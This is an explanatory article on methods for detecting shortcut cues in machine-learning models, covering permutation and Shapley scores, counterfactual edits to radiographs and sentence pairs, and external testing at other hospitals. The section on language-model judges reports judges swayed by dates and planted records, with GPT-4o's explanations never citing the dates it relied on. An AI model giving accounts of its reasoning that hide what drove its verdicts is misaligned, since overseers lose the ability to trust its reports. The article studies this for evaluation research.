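A decision tree makes a prediction by sending an example to one of its end points, or leaves, and using the training examples that ended up there. TRIP measures how far an example is from those training examples, averaged over the forest:

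$$\bar d(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{x_\ell\in\mathcal L_i(x)}d(x,x_\ell)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}|\mathcal L_i(x)|}.$$

The forest has *t* trees, $\mathcal L_i(x)$ is the set of training examples in the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *i*, and *d* is the distance between two examples. A large average suggests that the forest is extrapolating.

Some distance is normal, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training. This column is unrelated to everything else, so shuffling it can't create an implausible combination. For every example, they compare the distance after shuffling the column being tested with the distance after shuffling the random one. They then swap the two distances at random within each pair, many times, to see how often chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce such a difference,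 so the tested column's permutation score is suspect.

In a simulation with eight columns and 500 examples, TRIP gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for two columns with a correlation of 0.75, while the median p-value for each independent column was well above 0.5. TRIP also detected the dependence between two columns that were the sine and cosine of the same angle. These columns depend on each other completely but have no correlation, so a check of ordinary correlations would have missed them.

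In another simulation, six of the eight columns formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent columns last, but conditional shuffling ranked them first. TRIP flagged the six correlated columns. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct, so a reader who agrees with Zhu and Apley will accept TRIP's evidence of extrapolation but not the conditional scores.

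TRIP weakens as columns are added, because in many dimensions all distances become similar. In tests with 50 to 150 examples and up to 250 columns, it increasingly failed to flag dependent columns. Foote and Krizanc suggest merging columns first, and reduced 630 gene measurements to seven combinations. However, a merged column may no longer show which field is responsible for a shortcut. Neural networks have no leaves, so TRIP would need a different measure of distance to test them.

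### A port and its copy

An invented example shows how far the tests can differ. Half the traffic is attacks, labelled +1, and half is harmless, labelled −1. Three columns, *P*, *T* and *S*, also take only these two values. The port column *P* matches the label 95% of the time, and *T* is an exact copy of *P*, perhaps from a second program that records the same fact. *S* is a signal from the packet's contents that matches the label 80% of the time. Given the label, errors in *S* are independent of errors in *P*.

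Two models classify the traffic:

$$f_1=\operatorname{sign}(P+T+0.9S),\qquad f_2=\operatorname{sign}(P+0.3S).$$

In natural data *P* and *T* always agree, so together they contribute +2 or −2 to model 1's total, and *S* can't change its sign. In model 2, *S* can't override *P*. Both models therefore give the answer indicated by the port on every natural input, and they are right on 95% of them.

Retraining without either *P* or *T* does not lower accuracy, because the new model can use the one that remains. Removing both lowers the best achievable accuracy to 80%, which a model can reach using *S* alone. The results of tests on the two fixed models are more complicated.

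| Change to the test data | Model 1 accuracy | Model 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| *P* set to zero | 95% | 80% |
| *P* shuffled | 87.5% | 50% |
| *T* set to zero | 95% | 95% |
| *T* shuffled | 87.5% | 95% |
| *S* shuffled | 95% | 95% |
| *P* and *T* shuffled together | 50% | 50% |

With *P* set to zero, model 1 still has *T*, whose vote of 1 outweighs the 0.9 from *S*. Accuracy stays at 95%, even though *P* has as much weight as any other column. Shuffling *P* lowers accuracy to an average of 87.5%. Half the time the shuffled value agrees with *T*, and accuracy is 95%. The other half of the time *P* and *T* cancel, *S* determines the output, and accuracy is 80%.

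Model 2 has no second copy of *P* to use, so when *P* is set to zero, its predictions depend on *S* and accuracy is 80%. Shuffling *P* reduces accuracy to chance, because a random port value still outweighs *S*. Shuffling *T* has no effect because model 2 doesn't use it.

Model 1's loss of 7.5 points comes entirely from inputs in which *P* and *T* disagree, and the collection contains no such inputs. Conditional shuffling wouldn't create any, because given *T*, the only plausible value of *P* is the one already there. The data would stay the same, and neither model would lose any points. Any other method that uses only the models' outputs on natural inputs also can't distinguish model 1 from model 2, because both models give the same outputs on those inputs.

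Whether the difference matters depends on what could change in use. If a software update broke the program that records *P* but left *T* alone, model 1 would keep most of its accuracy and model 2 would lose all of its advantage over chance. The shuffled scores predict this correctly, even though they come from inputs that could not have occurred before the update. If attackers moved to other ports, *P* and *T* would change together and the two models would fail equally, which only the last row of the table predicts.

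### Sharing the credit among columns

Some researchers deal with copies by dividing the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, adds the columns one at a time in every possible order and averages what each column contributes when it arrives. With *p* columns it is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[V\big(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}\big)-V\big(S_{\pi,j}\big)\Big],$$

where π runs over the orders, $S_{\pi,j}$ is the set of columns that arrive before *j*, and *V* is the value of a set of columns. *V* can be defined in many ways. In the port example, let it be the accuracy of the best model trained on those columns alone, minus the 50% expected from guessing.

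| Order of arrival | *P* adds | *T* adds | *S* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, *T*, *S* | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| *P*, *S*, *T* | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| *T*, *P*, *S* | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| *T*, *S*, *P* | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| *S*, *P*, *T* | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| *S*, *T*, *P* | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Average | 17.5 | 17.5 | 10 |

The shares add up to the full gain of 45 points, and the identical columns get equal shares. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists both properties among the four that define the Shapley value. The shares at least show that *P* and *T* are informative, which the retraining test on single columns does not.

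These shares describe the dataset, though, not either of the two models. *T* gets 17.5 points although model 2 never reads it, and *S* gets 10 although it never changes either model's answer on natural data. The shares also depend on how many copies there are. Without *T*, *P* would get 30 points and *S* would get 15. Adding *T*, a copy with no new information, raises the port's combined share to 35 and cuts *S*'s share by a third.

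Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, raise a similar objection to dividing credit among columns. When many columns are copies of one another, each can look unimportant, and a column that doesn't affect the outcome can get a large share because it is correlated with columns that do. They prefer to measure how much the loss increases when a column is left out, because this is easy to interpret, and they add a correction for correlation. The correction divides by how much of the column the others fail to predict, which is zero for an exact copy, so it can't be used there. They argue that it is then reasonable to say the data can't reveal the column's separate importance. That seems right for *P* and *T* if the question is about the data. If it is about a fixed model, anyone can read the weights or feed in inputs where *P* and *T* disagree.

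Computation is another obstacle. The formula for one of *d* columns involves $2^{d-1}$ sets of other columns, and each set requires a separately trained model. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that even approximating the result well by random sampling may require training thousands of models when the dataset is large.

Many popular tools avoid retraining by computing Shapley values from one fixed model, and they then face the same choice about implausible inputs. Zhu and Apley work through a linear model that uses $X_1$ with weight $\beta_1$ and ignores $X_2$. Both columns have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. If the method fills in missing columns with plausible values, the averaged squared Shapley values are

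$$\Big(1-\tfrac{3\rho^2}{4}\Big)\beta_1^2\ \text{ for } X_1,\qquad \tfrac{\rho^2}{4}\beta_1^2\ \text{ for } X_2.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the ignored column scores about half as much as the one the model uses. Filling in values without regard to the other columns correctly gives the ignored column zero, but brings back the extrapolation. Mase and colleagues use only real observations and accept that unused columns get credit as a result. This is an advantage for their purpose, because they study whether predictions about criminal defendants are unfair by race when the algorithm never received race as an input. Testing whether a detector uses the port column requires a method that gives unused columns no credit.

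*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each column by its minimum contribution across the orders in which columns can be added, whereas the Shapley value uses the average. In the paper's example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the label is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two columns add nothing, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for $X_3$. The minimum is 0 for both redundant columns and 1 for $X_3$.

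In the port example, the minimum is zero for all three columns. Any one of them can be dropped without reducing accuracy, but dropping all three would leave the classifier guessing. Zheng and Raskutti's rule identifies the smallest sufficient set only when that set is unique, and here it isn't, because either copy of the port is sufficient. The port is right about 99% of the time when *S* agrees with *P* and about 83% of the time when they disagree, so a measure that rewards well-judged confidence, unlike accuracy, would give *S* some credit even when *P* is already included.

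### Cues that need two fields

Copies make each column look unnecessary. The opposite problem arises when two columns together reveal the label but each looks useless alone. Feng and colleagues built such a case from the SNLI sentence pairs, where researchers had already found cues in the hypothesis by using hypothesis-only models. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair of code words determined the label.

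| Premise code | With hypothesis code B | With hypothesis code D | With hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, a model can do no better than chance from one code word, but it can be right every time from both, without using the meaning of either sentence. Partial-input tests on the premise and on the hypothesis would both fail to detect this shortcut.

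Removing or shuffling one code word would reveal the problem. If a model were trained on only these nine combinations, shuffling the premise code would drop its accuracy from 100% to about 33%, and a model retrained without that code could only guess. Shuffling would create no impossible inputs, since all nine combinations occur naturally. Single-column removal therefore detects this cue but not the duplicated port, while single-column training does the opposite.

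Feng and his co-authors also looked for combined cues in the real SNLI data. Their BERT classifier reached 70.10% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added just the last noun of the premise, a 15% reduction in errors. With both full sentences, it reached 88.28%.

In one of those examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered entailment, but with "camera" added, the model correctly answered contradiction. This may be because children near a camera are usually smiling in the captions of similar training examples.

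The noun alone could hardly have helped, because SNLI pairs each premise with a hypothesis for every label, so the gain must come mostly from combining the noun with the hypothesis. Feng and his co-authors call the combination an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That may be too strict in some cases, since people do tend to smile at cameras and a sensible reader might use that fact. Still, a model that answers from the hypothesis and one noun isn't comparing two sentences, and a hypothesis-only test would not have detected this.

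Filtering a dataset with partial-input models can leave cues that depend on combining parts of the input. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about how a situation continues, uses wrong answers chosen to fool partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and his co-authors take this as a sign that the filtering had made the questions just hard enough for the classifiers used as filters. The result is at most suggestive, because a stronger model might also simply be better at the task.

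*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) finds shortcuts that combine words in a question with objects in the accompanying photograph. Earlier work had concentrated on answers that can be guessed from the question alone, such as the colour of the sky. The researchers searched a popular training set for simple rules that predict answers from these combinations, then collected test examples on which the rules give the wrong answer. Leading models of the time did poorly on these examples, and existing methods for reducing bias helped little.

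A low score on such examples doesn't show how much a model gains overall from combining its inputs. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) measures this for a fixed model *f* that takes a text *t* and a picture *v*. It replaces each output score with

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

The first term is the average score for this text over all the pictures, the second is the average for this picture over all the texts, and the third corrects for counting the overall average twice. The result keeps what each input contributes separately and discards what depends on the pair. If accuracy stays about the same, the model gained little from combining the inputs. In the code-word example, accuracy would fall to chance. The method could be applied to a metadata block and a behavioural block, but it too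 mixes parts of different examples and can create pairs that never occur. It also measures the use of any interaction, including legitimate ones such as properly comparing two sentences.

### Testing groups of columns

Hooker and Mentch say that the most reliable check they know for correlated columns is to remove or shuffle pairs jointly and then retrain. Single-column scores can't substitute for it. If two columns each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, a linear model's score for shuffling both together is proportional to

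$$\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\beta_1\beta_2\rho,$$

and the last term appears in neither column's own score. With both weights equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the joint score is 3.8, while the separate scores add up to 2. If the weights have opposite signs, the joint score is only 0.2. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that add up a separate curve for each column. The importance of a pair with conflicting effects fell towards zero as their correlation approached 1.

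Suspect columns are therefore worth testing both singly and in groups. A joint shuffle should move all the columns in a group together, so that each example receives the whole set of values from one other example. This keeps *P* and *T* in agreement and avoids creating contradictions within the group, though the group may still contradict the remaining columns. Shuffling *P* and *T* separately would give 65% for model 1 instead of 50%, because they would cancel out half the time, leaving *S* to determine the prediction.

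*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends shuffling when groups of columns are nearly unrelated, since it takes less computation, and retraining when they are correlated. That advice suits choosing which columns to collect, but when testing for shortcuts it is better to do both. In the port example, shuffling *P* and *T* together gives 50% accuracy, which is what either existing model would have if ports stopped predicting attacks. Retraining without them gives 80%, which a replacement model could reach.

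Testing every group of columns is impractical. The 81 columns in the traffic collection that Roy and Minu audited form 3,240 pairs and far more larger groups. It is usually best to group columns by where they came from. Addresses, subnets and device names all identify a machine, so they belong in one group, and all the timestamps belong in another. These two groups should also be tested together, in case a cue depends on which machine was active on which day.

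When the origin of the columns is unclear, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one suspect column and building a group around it. They measure the loss from leaving that column out, add the remaining column most correlated with the group, measure the loss from leaving out the whole group, and repeat until every column is included. In principle the loss can never fall as the group grows, so a sudden rise after a long flat stretch suggests that the column just added was the last good substitute for the suspect column. This procedure would find *T* at the second step. It could miss a column like Feng's second code word, which is unrelated to the first and matters only in combination with it, so known pairs of that kind have to be added to the group by hand.

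## Editing one cue and leaving the rest intact

Like a permutation test, a counterfactual edit keeps the trained model fixed, but it changes one cue in one example instead of shuffling a whole column. The edited input should still resemble one the model could receive in use. For example, an edit could replace the marker in the corner of an X-ray with a different marker, but not with a blank rectangle, which would make the image implausible.

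Researchers can change the suspect cue without changing the correct answer, in which case a model that ignores the cue should give the same output. They can also change the core feature so that the correct answer changes, and a model that relies only on the cue will then keep its old answer.

When the output is a probability, researchers often measure the change in log-odds,

$$d=\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

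where *p* is the probability before the edit and *p′* the probability after it. A change of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

### Markers on chest radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks of the same kind on similar data. The COVID-negative images came from a collection of 112,120 radiographs from one American hospital, and the positives came from 408 radiographs that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

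The researchers used saliency maps, which score each pixel's influence on the output, to find cues worth editing. Their method gives pixel *i* of a radiograph *x* the score

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here *f* is the network's output, *x′* is a random COVID-negative training image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the method blends *x′* into *x*. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in the negative images and the output is sensitive to it as the images are blended. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

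DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to redraw negative radiographs so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the new class. This suggests they used features the generator had changed, but the result doesn't show which ones, because the generator changed them all together.

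To isolate one of these features, the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image and ran the trained network on both. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

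The results with random patches are evidence against the objection that pasting in any rectangle would disrupt the network's output. The patches are an imperfect match for a marker because most presumably contain no lettering. However, both images had a marker before and after the swap, and their scores moved in opposite directions, so the marker's style is the likely cause.

Saliency maps also highlighted the shoulders, which usually reached the top of the image in positive radiographs and sat slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, the log-odds rose by 6.57, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. The saliency map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

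These figures come from individual images, and a change in log-odds doesn't show whether the diagnosis changed. Even a millionfold increase in the odds can leave a probability low if it started low enough. The edits are strong evidence that the network used markers and positioning, but they don't measure how much of its accuracy came from them. The network also did worse on radiographs from other hospitals, but that result alone couldn't have shown that it relied on the markers.

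### Edits by an image generator

Many visual cues, unlike a marker, do not fit inside a small rectangle. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a disease to real chest radiographs that had no findings. In all four existing diagnostic models they tested, this also raised the predictions for other diseases. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

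The suspect cue here is another disease rather than metadata, but the study is useful because it examined the image generator's mistakes. Two radiology readers judged 745 of 800 edited images realistic. The generator also tended to enlarge the heart when the edit didn't call for it, in 35–50% of images for most of the other diseases and in 92% of those to which it added fluid in the lungs, where an enlarged heart is medically plausible. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may be right.

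Cooke and colleagues warn that the generator may also make changes people can't see. Two of their four models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever disease the generator had added. They may have learned to associate any abnormality with fluid, or they may have responded to a change the generator makes to every image. Running the radiographs through the generator without adding a disease would help separate these explanations, as the random patches did in the COVID-19 study.

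### Rewriting the context

Srikanth and Rudinger suspected that the hypothesis in a sentence pair contained cues, so they instead kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise until the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. They changed the label to entailment by rewriting the premise to have her riding the ox in the Sahara.

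They edited 300 examples from SNLI and 300 from a related dataset, δ-SNLI, which adds a third sentence and asks whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In the δ-SNLI examples, they kept the third sentence and rewrote the hypothesis. On the original δ-SNLI test set, a RoBERTa model that saw only the third sentence scored 0.65, and one that saw the full input scored 0.82. The corresponding SNLI models scored 0.70 and 0.91. They chose examples that either the partial-input model or a simple classifier based on short word sequences had answered correctly, because these were the most likely to contain a cue.

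The full-input models, without further training, had the following accuracy on the edited examples.

| Dataset | Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | neutral | 0.76 |
| SNLI | entailment | contradiction | 0.76 |
| SNLI | neutral | entailment | 0.42 |
| SNLI | neutral | contradiction | 0.78 |
| SNLI | contradiction | entailment | 0.90 |
| SNLI | contradiction | neutral | 0.78 |
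| δ-SNLI | weaker | stronger | 0.76 |
| δ-SNLI | stronger | weaker | 0.75 |

Srikanth and Rudinger summarise these results as consistently above 70%. The average for each dataset is above 70%, but the model got only 21 of 50 edits from neutral to entailment right. That gap is too large to be explained by chance variation in a sample of 50. The model doesn't have a general problem with entailment, since it scored 90% on edits from contradiction to entailment.

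One possible explanation is that the model treats the invented details common in neutral hypotheses as a sign of neutrality, regardless of the premise. Another is that these edits are harder to judge, because the new premise has to support every detail and people may disagree about whether it does. One author edited the examples and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. On SNLI they agreed with a kappa of 0.78, or on about 85% of examples if the labels were evenly spread. Some of the model's errors may therefore be on examples that people would also disagree about.

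*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found more direct evidence of reliance on the hypothesis by giving a RoBERTa model uninformative premises. The model's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on hypotheses from an easy subset of SNLI than on those from a hard subset, where it did worse than guessing. This result is compatible with the results on the edited examples, because a model may use an informative premise when it has one and rely on the hypothesis when it doesn't.

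Rewriting a premise can also introduce a new giveaway word. Srikanth and Rudinger checked for this by running the word-sequence classifier on the edited examples. It scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose many examples that the classifier had originally got right. Even so, they make it unlikely that the edits gave the full-input models an easy new cue.

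### Borrowing a premise from another example

Writing edits by hand limits how many models and datasets researchers can test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the process by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had labelled the original pair entailment or contradiction should change its answer. They call the percentage of these pairs for which it does so attentiveness. They adapted the test to reading comprehension, paraphrase detection and questions about pictures, and covered ten datasets.

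Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their answers 97–100% of the time. Models trained on MNLI, a larger one, did so 46.9–81.8% of the time. The model with the lowest figure had barely learned the task, with 60.9% accuracy, but BERT-large had 86.3% accuracy and still changed only 64.3% of its answers. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on part of the input depends on the dataset and the model.

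Their partial-input tests only partly predicted these results. Where such a test barely beat the majority-class rate, the full models were mostly attentive. On MNLI, hypothesis-only models did much better than that rate, and the full models were often inattentive. But in reading comprehension, question-only models scored as high as 98.5%, yet the full models were at least 96% attentive. The question-only test inserted the answer into an unrelated passage, where a model might find it just because it didn't fit the passage, so this contrast is weaker than the scores suggest.

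The studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ. Srikanth and Rudinger tested one type of model on premises that still concerned the same scene, and the new label could be any of the three. Elazar and colleagues tested many models on unrelated premises, so the new label was always the one for unrelated inputs. They left out SNLI because its captions so often mention a man, a woman or a dog that random pairs can seem to describe the same scene. In a sample of 50 random SNLI pairs, only 70% were neutral.

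RoBERTa-base, the one model tested in both studies, had surprisingly similar results. It averaged 73% on the hand-edited SNLI examples and changed 73.4% of its answers on MNLI. The MNLI result is more worrying, because detecting that a premise is about something else entirely should be easier than following a careful rewrite. In both tests, the model failed to respond correctly to the change in roughly a quarter of cases, too many to support a general claim that such models don't ignore context.

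A high attentiveness score can come from a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could pass by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs seldom do. When they added random pairs labelled neutral to the training data, one model's attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise more, or only to recognise mismatched pairs.

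### Automating the search and the edit

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used language models to propose cues as well as to edit them. Their system suggests surface patterns, writes a short program to detect each one, and keeps those associated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. The detection program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. The system counts a cue as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

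On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten cues that reached this stage, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten in the dataset.

BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of reviews used none of the 13 cues the system could test. They may still have relied on words such as "awful", because the test only measures reliance on a particular wording. The edit had to preserve the sentiment, so it would have replaced one negative expression with another, which the model may have used instead. Such words are legitimate evidence in sentiment analysis.

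Human reviewers found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label. But when an example contained several cues, the system usually removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what that cue contributes by itself.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, worked out how large the effect of an edit should be. Suppose the cue *s* and the relevant content of a text are independent once the label *Y* is known, and the model has learned the training probabilities exactly. Changing the cue from *s′* to *s* then shifts the log-odds by

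$$\lambda(s)-\lambda(s'),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(s\mid Y=1)}{P_{\text{train}}(s\mid Y=0)}.$$

The size of the shift depends only on how strongly the cue is associated with the label in training. If a two-valued cue matches the label 95% of the time in both classes, the shift is about 5.9, close to the fall of 5.63 in the marker experiment. The rise of 13.85 would correspond to a cue that matches the label about 99.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because real networks are often more confident than their data justify.

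Matton and colleagues applied such edits to six open-weight language models of between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the user added an opinion about it. On test data where these opinions were misleading, the models without task-specific training had an average AUC of 0.113, far worse than guessing. Averaging each model's predictions over all possible opinions raised it to 0.609. In a second task, the models distinguished lawyers from paralegals by their biographies. Averaging predictions over versions with the person's gender changed raised the AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792. The models evidently relied much more on the user's opinion than on gender.

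### Metadata shown to language models that grade text

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, and the judge often receives metadata along with the text. Each metadata field is easy to edit because it is on its own line.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing. These are net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out. A recent date may be a fair reason to trust a factual explanation, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better.

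GPT-4o's explanations of its choices never included the dates, so reading them would not have exposed the cue. Two of the open-weight models included dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions but still relied on them, shifting by more than 30 points.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, added a block of metadata to 20 fixed texts. The block stated that the text was a revision and gave a random low score as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of eight models lowered their ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, ratings fell by an average of 0.411 for GPT-4.1 and 0.706 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The block contained several new facts, so the effect can't be attributed to the score alone. In a follow-up test on one model and task, a warning to disregard the metadata didn't reduce the effect.

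More recent models also rely heavily on metadata. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited technical standards. In 24 cases a newer standard had replaced the cited one, and the models received the titles, dates and abstracts of both. The researchers then added one line from a faulty record, which listed the old standard as still in force.

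| Judge | Errors caught without the record | Errors caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Adding a line is a less controlled edit than swapping one, because any extra text might distract a model. Shah and colleagues largely ruled out distraction by keeping the line's content and presenting it as an unverified note. The first three models then caught most of the errors they had missed, though they also raised more false alarms. Their performance depended on how authoritative the record appeared.

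Relying on the record worked well when the record was correct, and the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. Where the record has gaps, relying on it becomes a shortcut that produces the same errors as a simple lookup. The sample is small and covers one collection of standards, but the drop recurred when the researchers removed a different random set of entries from the record.

### Cues that nobody edits

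If an edit leaves the output unchanged, the result applies only to the cue that the researcher changed. A radiograph's source may be recognisable from both its markers and its borders, so a network may barely react when only the markers change, as with the duplicated port column. Researchers can change both cues together, but only if they suspect both.

Some cues are also too diffuse to edit cleanly. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest radiograph, and no small patch contains that information. An image generator could try to change the patient's apparent sex, but it might also alter signs of disease.

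Automated searches reduce the need to guess the cue in advance, but each has limits. *UNMASK* can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes many differences of topic and style. The generative network in the COVID-19 study could change features that nobody had named, but a person still had to identify what had changed in the redrawn images.

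## Testing at other hospitals and on other app stores

Edits and ablations test only the cues that researchers think of. Running the trained model on data from another hospital or app store doesn't require anyone to name a cue. With *f* for the trained model and *A* for its accuracy or AUC, the external loss is

$$L_{\text{ext}}=A(f,D_{\text{home}})-A(f,D_{\text{new}}).$$

This loss in performance combines the effects of all the cues that fail to carry over, including those nobody suspected. That total matters more to a hospital buying the model than the effect of any one field. But it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two sources, and it doesn't show which cue failed.

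### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran this test on 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on radiographs from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

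| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each performed significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither performed significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 radiographs with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in performance.

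The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set. Within each hospital, though, it was no better than a model trained there alone. The extra came from comparisons between hospitals. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so a network can improve its pooled score by rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier. A rule that ranks images by hospital and ignores everything else has an AUC of

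$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12(1+a-b),$$

where *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of the other images that do. In the full collection these are 0.915 and 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

The Indiana patients all come from one source, so knowing the hospital can't help a model rank them, and the pooled model's AUC fell to 0.815. That was still higher than either single-hospital model's AUC there, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A buyer should therefore compare models by their external scores, not by how much their scores drop in external testing.

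To test the hospital cue more directly, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
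| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The external loss was 0.007 when the rates were equal and 0.258 in the last row. Indiana's patients and labels were the same throughout, so they can't explain the increase. The increase is therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than a single external loss. But the lower Indiana scores may have a second cause. In the most unequal sets, nearly all the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, so the network was trained on less varied examples of pneumonia.

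### How a radiograph reveals its scanner

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image. It was right for 99.95% of NIH radiographs, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side strongly influenced its predictions, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital system, because other parts of the image were also enough to identify it. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

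Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable radiographs by department, and correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, making air look white, and with distinctive printed text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images afterwards. A model trained and used at a single hospital can therefore still rely on scanner cues.

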